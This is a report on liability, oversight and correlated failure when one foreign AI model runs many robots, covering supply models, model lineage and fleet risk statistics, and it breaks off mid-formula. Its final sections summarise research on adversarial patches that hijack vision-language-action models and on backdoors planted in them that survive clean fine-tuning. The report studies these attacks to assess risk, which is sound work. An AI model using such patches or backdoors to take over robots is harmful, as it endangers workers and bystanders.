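# Liability and oversight when one foreign AI model runs many of a country's robots

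## How one model comes to run many robots

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that one company trains on data from many robots, and often on video of people working, and that other companies then adapt to particular machines and tasks. For decades, the firm that built an industrial robot usually supplied the software that controlled it. A robot maker can now rent, license or download a general model, often one trained by a foreign company, and the same model may run a kitchen arm, a wheel loader and a humanoid. If one of these robots injures someone, it is not obvious who should pay (liability) or whether anyone close to the robot could have found and corrected the fault beforehand (oversight).

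In this report, a model is foreign when its supplier is based outside the country where companies make, sell or use the robots. American models in Japanese, European or Chinese robots are therefore foreign, as are Chinese models in American robots.

### One control cycle

Most of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, from the American company Physical Intelligence, in enough detail to follow a single cycle of its operation.

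The model receives images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist, and sometimes one at the rear), a few earlier frames from each, and the position of the robot's joints. It also receives a written prompt that names the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the immediate step, such as "pick up the peeler". The prompt also gives a speed, a quality score of 5 out of 5, and a statement that the attempt contains no mistakes. Physical Intelligence trained the model on poor and failed attempts as well as good ones, each with a label, so asking for a 5 steers the model towards the behaviour that went with high scores. A second model can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

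A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, called the backbone, processes all this. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", then starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 commands for the joints. Most of the robots in the paper take 50 commands a second, so each set covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set, so it switches every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The arm keeps moving while the model computes, so Physical Intelligence trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

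The last stage is a proportional-derivative controller, a standard formula that converts each target position into a push on the joint. In its usual form the push is

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

where q is the joint's position, q̇ its speed, and the two constants set how hard the motor pulls towards the target and how strongly it brakes. There is no term for a child's hand. Avoiding the hand is up to the model, or to separate safeguards that the robot maker adds. An engineer who wants to know why the arm went left will also find no written rule to consult, only several billion parameters.

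### What each stage of training contributes

The backbone's maker trains it on images and text, mostly gathered from the web, from which it learns things such as what a peeler looks like and what "the largest plate" refers to. The model then learns movement from data on robots and people. For its GR00T N1.7 model, NVIDIA (2026) used 20,854 hours of video that people had recorded from their own point of view while working, and found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed. The field calls these two stages together pretraining, and the robot maker has no part in either.

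Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data for one robot or task. It is a comparatively small stage, and the one a robot maker can do itself. For *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), NVIDIA adapted the model to pick up an apple and put it down with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, using 402 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the robot through a headset. NVIDIA's developer guide covers a simulated version of the same task, with about 400 demonstrations. The command in the guide retrains the visual part, the action part and the link between them, but not the language model, so a robot maker that follows the guide ships a large block of parameters it has never altered.

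Pretraining can make fine-tuning unnecessary for some jobs. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, with no extra training for the task, often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On unfamiliar tasks, or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. They add that the dataset is so large that it is hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar. A customer who never had the data would find this even harder than the company that assembled it.

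### From supplier to bystander

Any dispute about such a robot involves the same four parties. The model supplier trains the shared model and provides it to others. The robot maker builds the model into a machine and sells the machine under its own name. The deployer, such as a warehouse operator, hospital or restaurant chain, puts the machine to work. The injured person may be an employee of the deployer or a passer-by who has no contract with any of the other three. Either way, that person cannot tell from the outside whose model the robot was running.

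Skild AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, is a clear example of the first role. Tutova (2026) reports in a contributor's article, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, that investors value it at more than $14 billion and that its software runs hundreds of machines in factories, although the company builds no robots. In other cases the roles overlap. A company may both build and operate its robots, and a model supplier may have started from another developer's model, which adds a fifth party further up the chain.

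How much each party can see and do depends mainly on how the model is delivered to the robot. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts can change them, particularly for logs and the timing of updates.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | Who controls updates | Who sees the logs | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference: the model runs on the supplier's servers | The supplier | The supplier, unless the contract lets a customer stay on an older version | The supplier receives the images and robot states; the customer has whatever it records itself | The supplier, immediately; a network failure has the same effect |
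| Licensed weights: the supplier delivers a copy under contract | The robot maker or deployer, and the supplier | The supplier issues versions; the customer normally decides when to install them | The robot maker or deployer; the supplier only if the software sends data back | The supplier can end the licence; the copy keeps working unless it contains a technical lock |
| Open weights: anyone may download the parameters | Everyone who has downloaded them | The robot maker; the publisher cannot alter existing copies | The robot maker or deployer | Nobody can switch off existing copies; the publisher can withdraw the download and, under some licences, the permission |
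| Hidden base model: the supplier built its model on another company's | The supplier holds an altered copy and may pass it on | The supplier decides which base to use and when to replace it | The base model's maker receives nothing | The base model's maker has nothing to switch off |

The fourth form always occurs together with one of the others, because the intermediate supplier still has to deliver its own model somehow.

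### Hosted inference: the Physical Intelligence API

On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of an API, a service that other companies' software can call over a network. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how a customer uploads recordings from its own robot, starts fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and then runs the resulting model through Physical Intelligence's servers. The announcement names about twenty companies, in fields such as food preparation, farming and heavy machinery. Almond, in San Francisco, builds a two-armed robot. After four days of work with the API, one of these robots was smoothing the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Actor's wheel loader in Utah scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence describes the loader as a real commercial deployment, but many of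 the other projects look more like trials.

Most of the applications shown, "from Japan to Switzerland to deployments across the United States", used hosted inference. For the Japanese and Swiss users, this is the most complete form of dependence on a foreign supplier, because the model that chooses the robot's movements runs remotely. Physical Intelligence also presents its ability to update the underlying models rapidly as an advantage. It often will be, because a correction can reach every customer at once, but a mistake in an update would spread in the same way.

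The company acknowledges that some early users had trouble with their network connections. If the hosted models share π0.7's design, the signal's trip to the server and back, plus the computation, would have to fit within about a quarter of a second. If the connection dropped, the robot would have at most a second of planned movement left, and the robot maker would need to have decided in advance what it does after that.

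A supplier can choose to publish a model's weights instead of hosting the model itself. Physical Intelligence did this with two earlier models, π0 and π0.5, which anyone can download. A robot maker can keep those models on its own computers permanently, but it would be using an older model.

### A hidden base: the lineage of GR00T N1.7

NVIDIA, the American chip company, distributes GR00T N1.7 as open weights, so a robot maker can run it without any connection to NVIDIA. The model appears to be American. In its April 2026 release article, NVIDIA named the backbone as Cosmos-Reason2-2B, another of its own products, and mentioned no outside company. The later developer guide adds in brackets that the backbone has the "Qwen3-VL architecture". A reader could take this to mean that NVIDIA copied a design and trained it from scratch.

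NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, the documentation for the backbone, lists Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct as the base model and states that NVIDIA "post-trained" Cosmos from it, meaning that NVIDIA trained the finished model further. Qwen is the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The chain for the apple-moving robot therefore runs from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B to NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-2B, then to GR00T N1.7, then to the version with 402 demonstrations, and ends in a humanoid from Hangzhou. The page for the apple model gives only GR00T N1.7 as its base, so a buyer has to open the documentation of a component to find Qwen.

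A robot maker can end up with a model of this ancestry without choosing it. GR00T N1.6 had a different backbone, called Eagle, so upgrading to N1.7 also replaces the backbone. NVIDIA described the upgrade as a "drop-in swap". The developer changes the path to the model in one command and keeps the robot's existing settings.

Alibaba has no connection to a robot that runs GR00T, so it cannot update or stop the robot or receive images from it. The robot's model does inherit what the base model learned, including any faults that survive the later training. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 also builds on other companies' models. Its backbone started as Google's Gemma 3, and the separate model that generates its images of the near future started as BAGEL, which comes from ByteDance in China. Such borrowing is common because training a vision-language model from scratch is expensive and good ones are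 free to download.

The licences along the chain differ too. NVIDIA's guide lists GR00T 1.7 under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Cosmos-Reason2-2B comes under NVIDIA's own open model licence, whose grant is both "perpetual" and "revocable". That licence ends automatically if a user disables a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Under its terms, NVIDIA supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability unless the law requires it to, and the user must cover claims that third parties bring against NVIDIA. Anyone who distributes a product derived from Cosmos must also display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos", from which a buyer would learn nothing about Alibaba.

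Robot makers get most of these files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every builder and would not require NVIDIA's hardware. Robot makers depend on that promise for future downloads, but not for copies already on their computers.

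### Dependence in several directions

Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoids, and many of them rely on NVIDIA. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that China is NVIDIA's most eager customer for robot technology and that Chinese firms showed products built on it at a Beijing exhibition. According to the same account, LG in South Korea has announced a humanoid based on NVIDIA's robot model. A product described as "built on NVIDIA technology" may use only its chips or simulator, so the description does not show that the product runs GR00T itself. The same caution applies to NVIDIA's list of adopters, which includes Germany's NEURA Robotics and Switzerland's ANYbotics. These companies are integrating components of the platform such as its simulation and remote-control tools.

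NVIDIA in turn relies on Chinese hardware. It validated GR00T N1.7 on robots from Unitree and AgiBot, the two largest Chinese makers, and its reference humanoid design uses a Unitree chassis, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The US import ban could disrupt such partnerships. Some Chinese makers are also training their own models. Galbot, for example, has developed a VLA for industrial work.

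### How many robots, and doing what

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, 59% of them in China. Nearly all of these predate robot foundation models or run without one, so the total is a poor guide to how many robots share a model. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, mainly for transport, hospitality and cleaning, according to a federation release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

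Humanoids are a closer proxy because developers design so many of the new models for them, and their numbers are rising fast. The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 shipments in 2025. Another firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the latest growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places.

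Shipment totals show little about the work robots do, though. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that entertainment, performance, data production and research still made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, puts guiding visitors and helping in shops at about 19%, manufacturing at 13%, and warehouses and logistics at 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore account for roughly 4,000 of some 22,000 robots. Some of these do real production work, such as AgiBot's robots on electronics and car-parts lines. In April, IDC (2026) found more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in industry.

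Other counts disagree. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments in the same half-year as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since a humanoid that dances at a shopping centre for a fee could count as either entertainment or commerce. The robotics federation's figure for 2025, about 7,000 full-size humanoids, is similarly ambiguous. Its release describes them as machines for commercial use beyond research, but CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports the federation as saying that most buyers wanted them for developing AI models. In the release, the federation also says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely, in which case the model may not be in control at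 all.

None of these series counts robots by the model they run, and humanoid counts leave out the arms, loaders and kitchen machines that Physical Intelligence's customers use. A regulator that wanted to know how many robots in its country run on one foreign model would have to ask the suppliers, and even they would not know if the model's weights were open.

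## Why a shared model changes the size of accidents

When robots share a model, one fault can make many of them fail at about the same time. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a power cut that stops every pump in a building is another example. Ten thousand robots that share a model will not necessarily have more accidents than ten thousand that don't, and may have fewer, but many of the accidents can happen together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a similar problem among AI agents, where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

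### A fleet of 10,000 robots

Suppose that each of N robots has a probability p of failing dangerously on a given day. The average number of failures is then Np, whether or not the robots have anything in common. The variance, which measures how widely the daily totals spread around that average, does depend on what they have in common:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two robots. It is 0 if one robot's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, and 1 if the two always fail together. The formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, so a correlation that would be negligible for two robots can account for most of the result for ten thousand.

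Suppose N is 10,000 and p is 1 in 100,000, which gives an average of 0.1 failures a day, or about 36 a year. If the failures are independent, about nine days in ten have no failures, and nearly all the others have one. A day with five or more would come about once in 36,000 years.

Suppose instead that all failures come from a shared trigger, such as a bad update or unusual lighting. The trigger occurs on 1 day in 1,000 and makes 1% of the robots fail. Each robot's chance of failing on a given day is still 1 in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100), and the average is still 0.1 failures a day. But the failures happen about 100 at a time, roughly once every 2.7 years.

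The correlation in this second case is small. Two particular robots both fail on a given day with probability 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million. Subtracting p² (the probability if they were independent) and dividing by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.01. An engineer who found that figure for a pair of robots would probably treat them as unrelated. Across the fleet, however, it raises the variance from 0.1 to about 10.1, roughly a hundredfold. Early experience can also be misleading, because there is a 69% chance that the trigger would not occur in a year and the whole fleet would have a perfect record.

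Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ_common = βλ  and  λ_independent = (1 − β)λ

β is the share of failures that come from a common cause. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million attempts. With a β of only 5%, both will fail together about 51 times in a million, and the common cause accounts for 50 of those.

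The basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every unit, which suits two pumps in one room better than robots in thousands of buildings. The fleet example is closer to the binomial failure rate model, an extension in which a shock gives each unit some chance of failing. All the failures in the example come from the trigger, so β is 100%. If β were 10%, with the trigger occurring once in 10,000 days and the other failures independent, the variance would still be about eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

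Even an accurate estimate of ρ is not enough to work out how bad the worst day could be. Suppose that 90% of failures are independent and the rest come from a much rarer trigger, which occurs once in 100,000 days and makes 10% of the robots fail. The values of p, ρ and the variance are almost the same as before, but the worst days now have about 1,000 failures instead of 100. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen also tested 67 language models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems.

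### Two models instead of one

An obvious response is to split the fleet between two models. If each runs 5,000 robots and has its own independent trigger, a bad day affects about 50 robots instead of 100. Bad days come twice as often, so the average number of affected robots stays the same, but the variance falls by half. Both triggers would occur on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

Splitting a fleet between two models reduces variance only to the extent that the models have separate triggers. GR00T N1.7 descends from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so a country could buy half its robots with GR00T and half with another supplier's model and still have two models that descend from Qwen3-VL. If half of each model's triggers came from a shared backbone, half of the reduction in variance would disappear, and if all of them did, the whole reduction would disappear.

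| Arrangement of 10,000 robots | Average failures a day | Variance | Typical bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | One robot, every week or two |
| One model, one shared trigger | 0.1 | 10.1 | About 100 robots, every 2.7 years |
| Two models, separate triggers | 0.1 | 5.1 | About 50 robots, every 1.4 years |
| Two models, half of the triggers in a common backbone | 0.1 | 7.6 | About 50 robots every 2.7 years, and about 100 every 5.5 years |

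The component-sharing hypothesis, which researchers trace to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), is that systems with common parts tend to fail on the same cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold explain when extra training can help. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training again with a different random start may remove them. Others arise because the data contain no examples of a case, so every model trained on those data can have the same blind spot. Their theorems concern simple classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests a problem for robots. If a backbone model was trained on almost no pictures of people lying on the floor, two suppliers who fine-tuned it on kitchen tasks would probably both inherit the gap.

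Different models can also fail together because of their surroundings. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that a fleet whose agents all run different models can still carry a common risk if the agents react to one another and the strength of that reaction varies with conditions. Robots that give way to each other in a crowded corridor might be an example.

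### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Software engineers began testing the assumption of independence about forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best when different teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255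 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The common faults the researchers analysed all involved versions from both universities, so the shared mistakes did not come from one university's teaching.

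Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this could happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, then

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result if programs fail independently, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause trouble and the remaining 1% each cause a tenth of programs to fail. A typical program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but two programs fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this, since the chance of a joint failure varies by input.

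In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of students. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a great deal. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times.

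Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected from independence. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but much less than the simple theory predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly found clear evidence of some gain in the older research but no agreement on its size.

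Different language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than expected.

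Brand is a rough guide to how much models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the structure of text from 38 models and used the results to select groups of five. When answering by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

### What carries over to robots

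At first sight, one of the 2026 results makes diversity look almost pointless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of language models to judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal states, choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the proportion of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Their formula for two models explains why:

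P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

These language models were wrong so often that many of their errors would have coincided by chance. Dangerous robot failures should be far rarer. In the fleet example, the first term, for chance, is 1 in 10 billion, and the second, for correlation, is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times larger. Almost all simultaneous failures would then come from correlation, so reducing it should help robots much more than it helped the language models.

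Other differences between the tests and real robots could make ρ lower or higher than the language results suggest. It could be much lower because every model in the language tests received the same question, while two robots in different buildings almost never see the same scene, and a wrong movement injures someone only if a person is within reach. But most of those tests compared different models. Robots that run the same model have the same parameters, and one update can change all of them overnight, so ρ could also be higher.

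Tests on actual robot models compare kinds of failure but don't measure whether failures coincide, so they do not settle the matter. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a study on real robot arms, every model sometimes repeated a useless movement or lost its grip, but the models differed widely in how well they recovered. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that different vision-language-action models tend to fail in different ways. No estimate of ρ appears to have been published for robots running one model, or for robots running two models with a common backbone.

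It would be hard to measure whether two models fail independently. At the rates in the example, a test of two robots side by side would last 10 million days on average before both failed on the same day. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, at very low failure rates, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions of software fail independently. A supplier that claims its two models are independent would need other evidence, such as a record of the data and components they share.

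### The debate over algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have debated a broader version of this problem, mostly using hiring as the example. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that sharing one algorithm can be harmful even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm chooses from the remaining candidates using its own ranking, and that independent judgement can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be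 better off if neither used it.

The conflict between private and collective interests also applies to accidents, although this exact mechanism does not, because robots do not compete for the same job candidate. A warehouse that picks the most reliable model reduces its own accident rate and has little reason to care that two hundred other warehouses have picked the same one.

Later papers question how much harm monoculture does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a broader class of hiring markets and concludes that the danger to overall welfare there does not seem grave. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the 2021 paper, respond to the main objections to monoculture. One objection is that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs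 is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way. They accept that several algorithms together can draw on more information, but argue that a single system could combine them. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm.

The reply about jobs is weak when applied to accidents, because there is no fixed number of injuries to share out. The point about correction is stronger, because investigators who trace an accident to a shared model have one model to examine, and what they learn applies to every robot that runs it.

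In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how researchers measure agreement between models. To show that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how much they would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues' baseline ignored that some questions are harder than others. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a weakness shared by all the models could look like a hard question, and they could not tell which explanation was right. The result also changed with the set of models they included.

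When a hundred robots fail on the same day, their shared model may have a flaw, or the situation may be so hard that any model would probably have failed. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) measures this difficulty as the probability that a randomly chosen model fails in situation x. The cause makes no difference to the people injured, but it matters for the remedy. A second model helps if the first has a flaw that the second doesn't share. If the situation is hard, the second model will probably fail too, and the money would be better spent on guards, slower speeds or keeping people out of the way.

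### When a hundred accidents at once are worse

One large supplier may build a better model than ten small ones could, because it can collect data from more robots, see rare failures sooner and fix them for every customer at once. Physical Intelligence claims this advantage for its hosted service. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the risk of sharing in a simulated financial market. Prices stayed closer to their true value as language models did more of the trading. But when the researchers gave all the models the same misleading commentary, errors grew with the models' share of trading, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they did all of it.

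Suppose a shared model halves the accident rate in the fleet example because its trigger occurs only once in 2,000 days. The country then has about 18 accidents a year instead of 36, though they still happen 100 at a time. If every accident counts equally, the shared model is better. A country should prefer separate, weaker models only if it considers a day with 100 accidents more than 200 times as bad as a day with one.

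An injured person is usually hurt just as badly whether one robot fails or many fail at once. For minor damage, such as scratched floors or broken crates, there is little reason to add a penalty because many accidents happened together. The clearest exception is when the losses exceed what someone can handle at once. A hundred injuries in one city might overwhelm its hospitals, though the same number spread across the country would not. If all the affected robots need a technician, most will have to wait.

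The company responsible may also be unable to pay every claim. If each accident leads to a $1 million claim and the company can pay $50 million a year, then with independent failures it would owe about $36 million in a typical year and would rarely fall short. With the original shared trigger, it would owe nothing in about seven years out of ten and $100 million or more in the others, so many victims would receive half or less of what they were due. Insurance can spread the cost over time, but an insurer that covers many users of one model faces the same concentrated losses, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) classes dependence on a few model providers as a single point of failure.

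Simultaneous failures also leave no time to learn from the first one, as when a hundred robots fail within an hour. When accidents come one by one, the first can lead to a recall or a repair that prevents the rest. A supplier can create some of that delay by sending each update to a few robots first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* includes a related proof that a fleet has a minimum risk of irreversible harm, which neither a larger fleet nor better detection can lower.

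Backups can fail for the same reason. A hospital might keep ten spare delivery robots. If the spares run the same model as the main robots, they can replace robots with flat batteries or worn motors, but a fault in the model may stop them all at the same time.

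## How a fault in the model reaches different robots

A fault at a model supplier can reach robots from several makers in four ways. It can be in the weights that every maker starts from, or arrive in an update. The servers that run the model can go down or respond slowly. The robots can also lose the model altogether if the supplier goes bankrupt, a government imposes sanctions or a licence changes.

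Nobody appears to have publicly traced an accident to a robot foundation model that several makers use. This is only mildly reassuring, because few robots running such models work near the public yet, and accident reports usually name the robot and its operator but not the model. The evidence on weights comes from experiments, mostly in simulators. The evidence on the other three routes comes mainly from fleets in which something other than the model failed, such as a server or a Bluetooth connection.

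### Weaknesses inherited from a backbone

An inherited fault arises when the training data leave out some situation, or when an outsider tampers with the data or the finished model file. The fault then passes with the parameters to every company further down the chain. If the weights are open, their publisher cannot recall them.

Ordinary errors of this sort are easy to find in tests. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a model that started to clean a dish when told to "put sponge in pot", which the paper attributes to patterns in the training data. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), which compares thirteen general-purpose models as robot controllers, reports errors common to Alibaba's older Qwen models, which often converted coordinates in the wrong direction or mixed up conventions for describing rotation. Such errors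 affected 47% to 82% of the calculations they ran. Newer Qwen models made fewer of them. All these Qwen models controlled robots by calling software tools, so a VLA with a Qwen backbone would not necessarily make the same errors.

It is harder to establish whether a backbone's weakness survives in the VLAs that companies build from it. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested this with patches, small visual patterns covering 5% of the camera image. They designed the patches to confuse the backbone, without access to the finished VLAs. They then tried them on three VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks for a robot arm, using four sets of ten tasks.

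Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and UniVLA, are built on the same vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. Patches designed using Prismatic cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 69% to 33% and UniVLA's from 93% to 46%. Much of that drop would have occurred with any patch, since random noise cut the rates to 49% and 68%. The inherited weakness therefore accounts for about 16 points of OpenVLA's loss and 22 of UniVLA's.

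The effect depended closely on which parts OpenVLA shared with the model used to design the patches. Pang and colleagues also designed patches on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same underlying language model as OpenVLA but a different image encoder, and these left OpenVLA with 44%. Patches designed on PaliGemma, which shares neither part, did no more damage than noise. Much of the weakness OpenVLA inherited thus seems to lie in its image encoder.

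The third VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, descends from PaliGemma but showed almost none of the weakness. It succeeded 97% of the time with no patch, 95% with noise and 94% with a patch designed on PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training π0.5 changed a large share of the backbone's parameters, and its action module refines each movement in several passes, which may smooth out a disturbance. They did not test these explanations separately. The second camera on π0.5 is unlikely to fully explain the result, because they put a patch in each camera's view. All the tests used simulation or still photographs, not a physical robot.

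Models can also share a weakness because they all have to solve the same problem. A VLA that controls an arm has to find that arm in the image before it works out how to move it. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a pattern that a model mistakes for its own arm. They developed the pattern on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on twelve models (OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each in four versions trained for different tasks), with 500 simulated attempts for each.

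| Model | Failure rate with no pattern | Failure rate with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four versions | 16% to 45% | 99.6% to 100% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 2% to 7% | 25% to 100% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 4% to 14% | 12% to 28% |

The four versions of UniVLA have the same design, but one had a 25% failure rate and another 100%. These two differ only in the tasks they learned last, so fine-tuning can make a large difference even when nobody intended it as a defence. Fu and colleagues also tried a plain picture of a robot arm, which raised the failure rate of one version of OpenVLA from 16% to 66% but affected the other two models much less. A second robot in view, or a poster of one, might have a similar effect with no attacker involved.

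### Planted faults that survive fine-tuning

Researchers have also put faults into robot models on purpose, to see whether a customer's own training removes them. Such a fault, called a backdoor, stays hidden until the robot sees a trigger, such as a particular object. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes backdoors that need changes to only 1% of the training data.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted faults in three pretrained VLAs and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting robot maker would. They ran two of the models in one simulator, LIBERO, and the third in another, SimplerEnv. They also put a tampered OpenVLA on a real Franka arm, which had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box. The table gives average success rates after the clean fine-tuning.

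| Model and setting | Untampered model, no trigger | Tampered model, no trigger | Tampered model, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulator | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| π0.5, simulator | 97% | 91% | 8% |
| SpatialVLA, simulator | 43% | 41% | 1% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 29% | 28% | 5% |

A robot maker that tested the tampered OpenVLA without the trigger would see almost nothing wrong. The result on a real robot arm is the most relevant but the least impressive, because even the untampered model failed about seven times in ten.

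Zhou and colleagues summarise the real-arm tests with an attack success rate of 79.8%, which is easy to misread. They calculate it for each task as

attack success = (1 − T₁/N₁) × (T₀/N₀)

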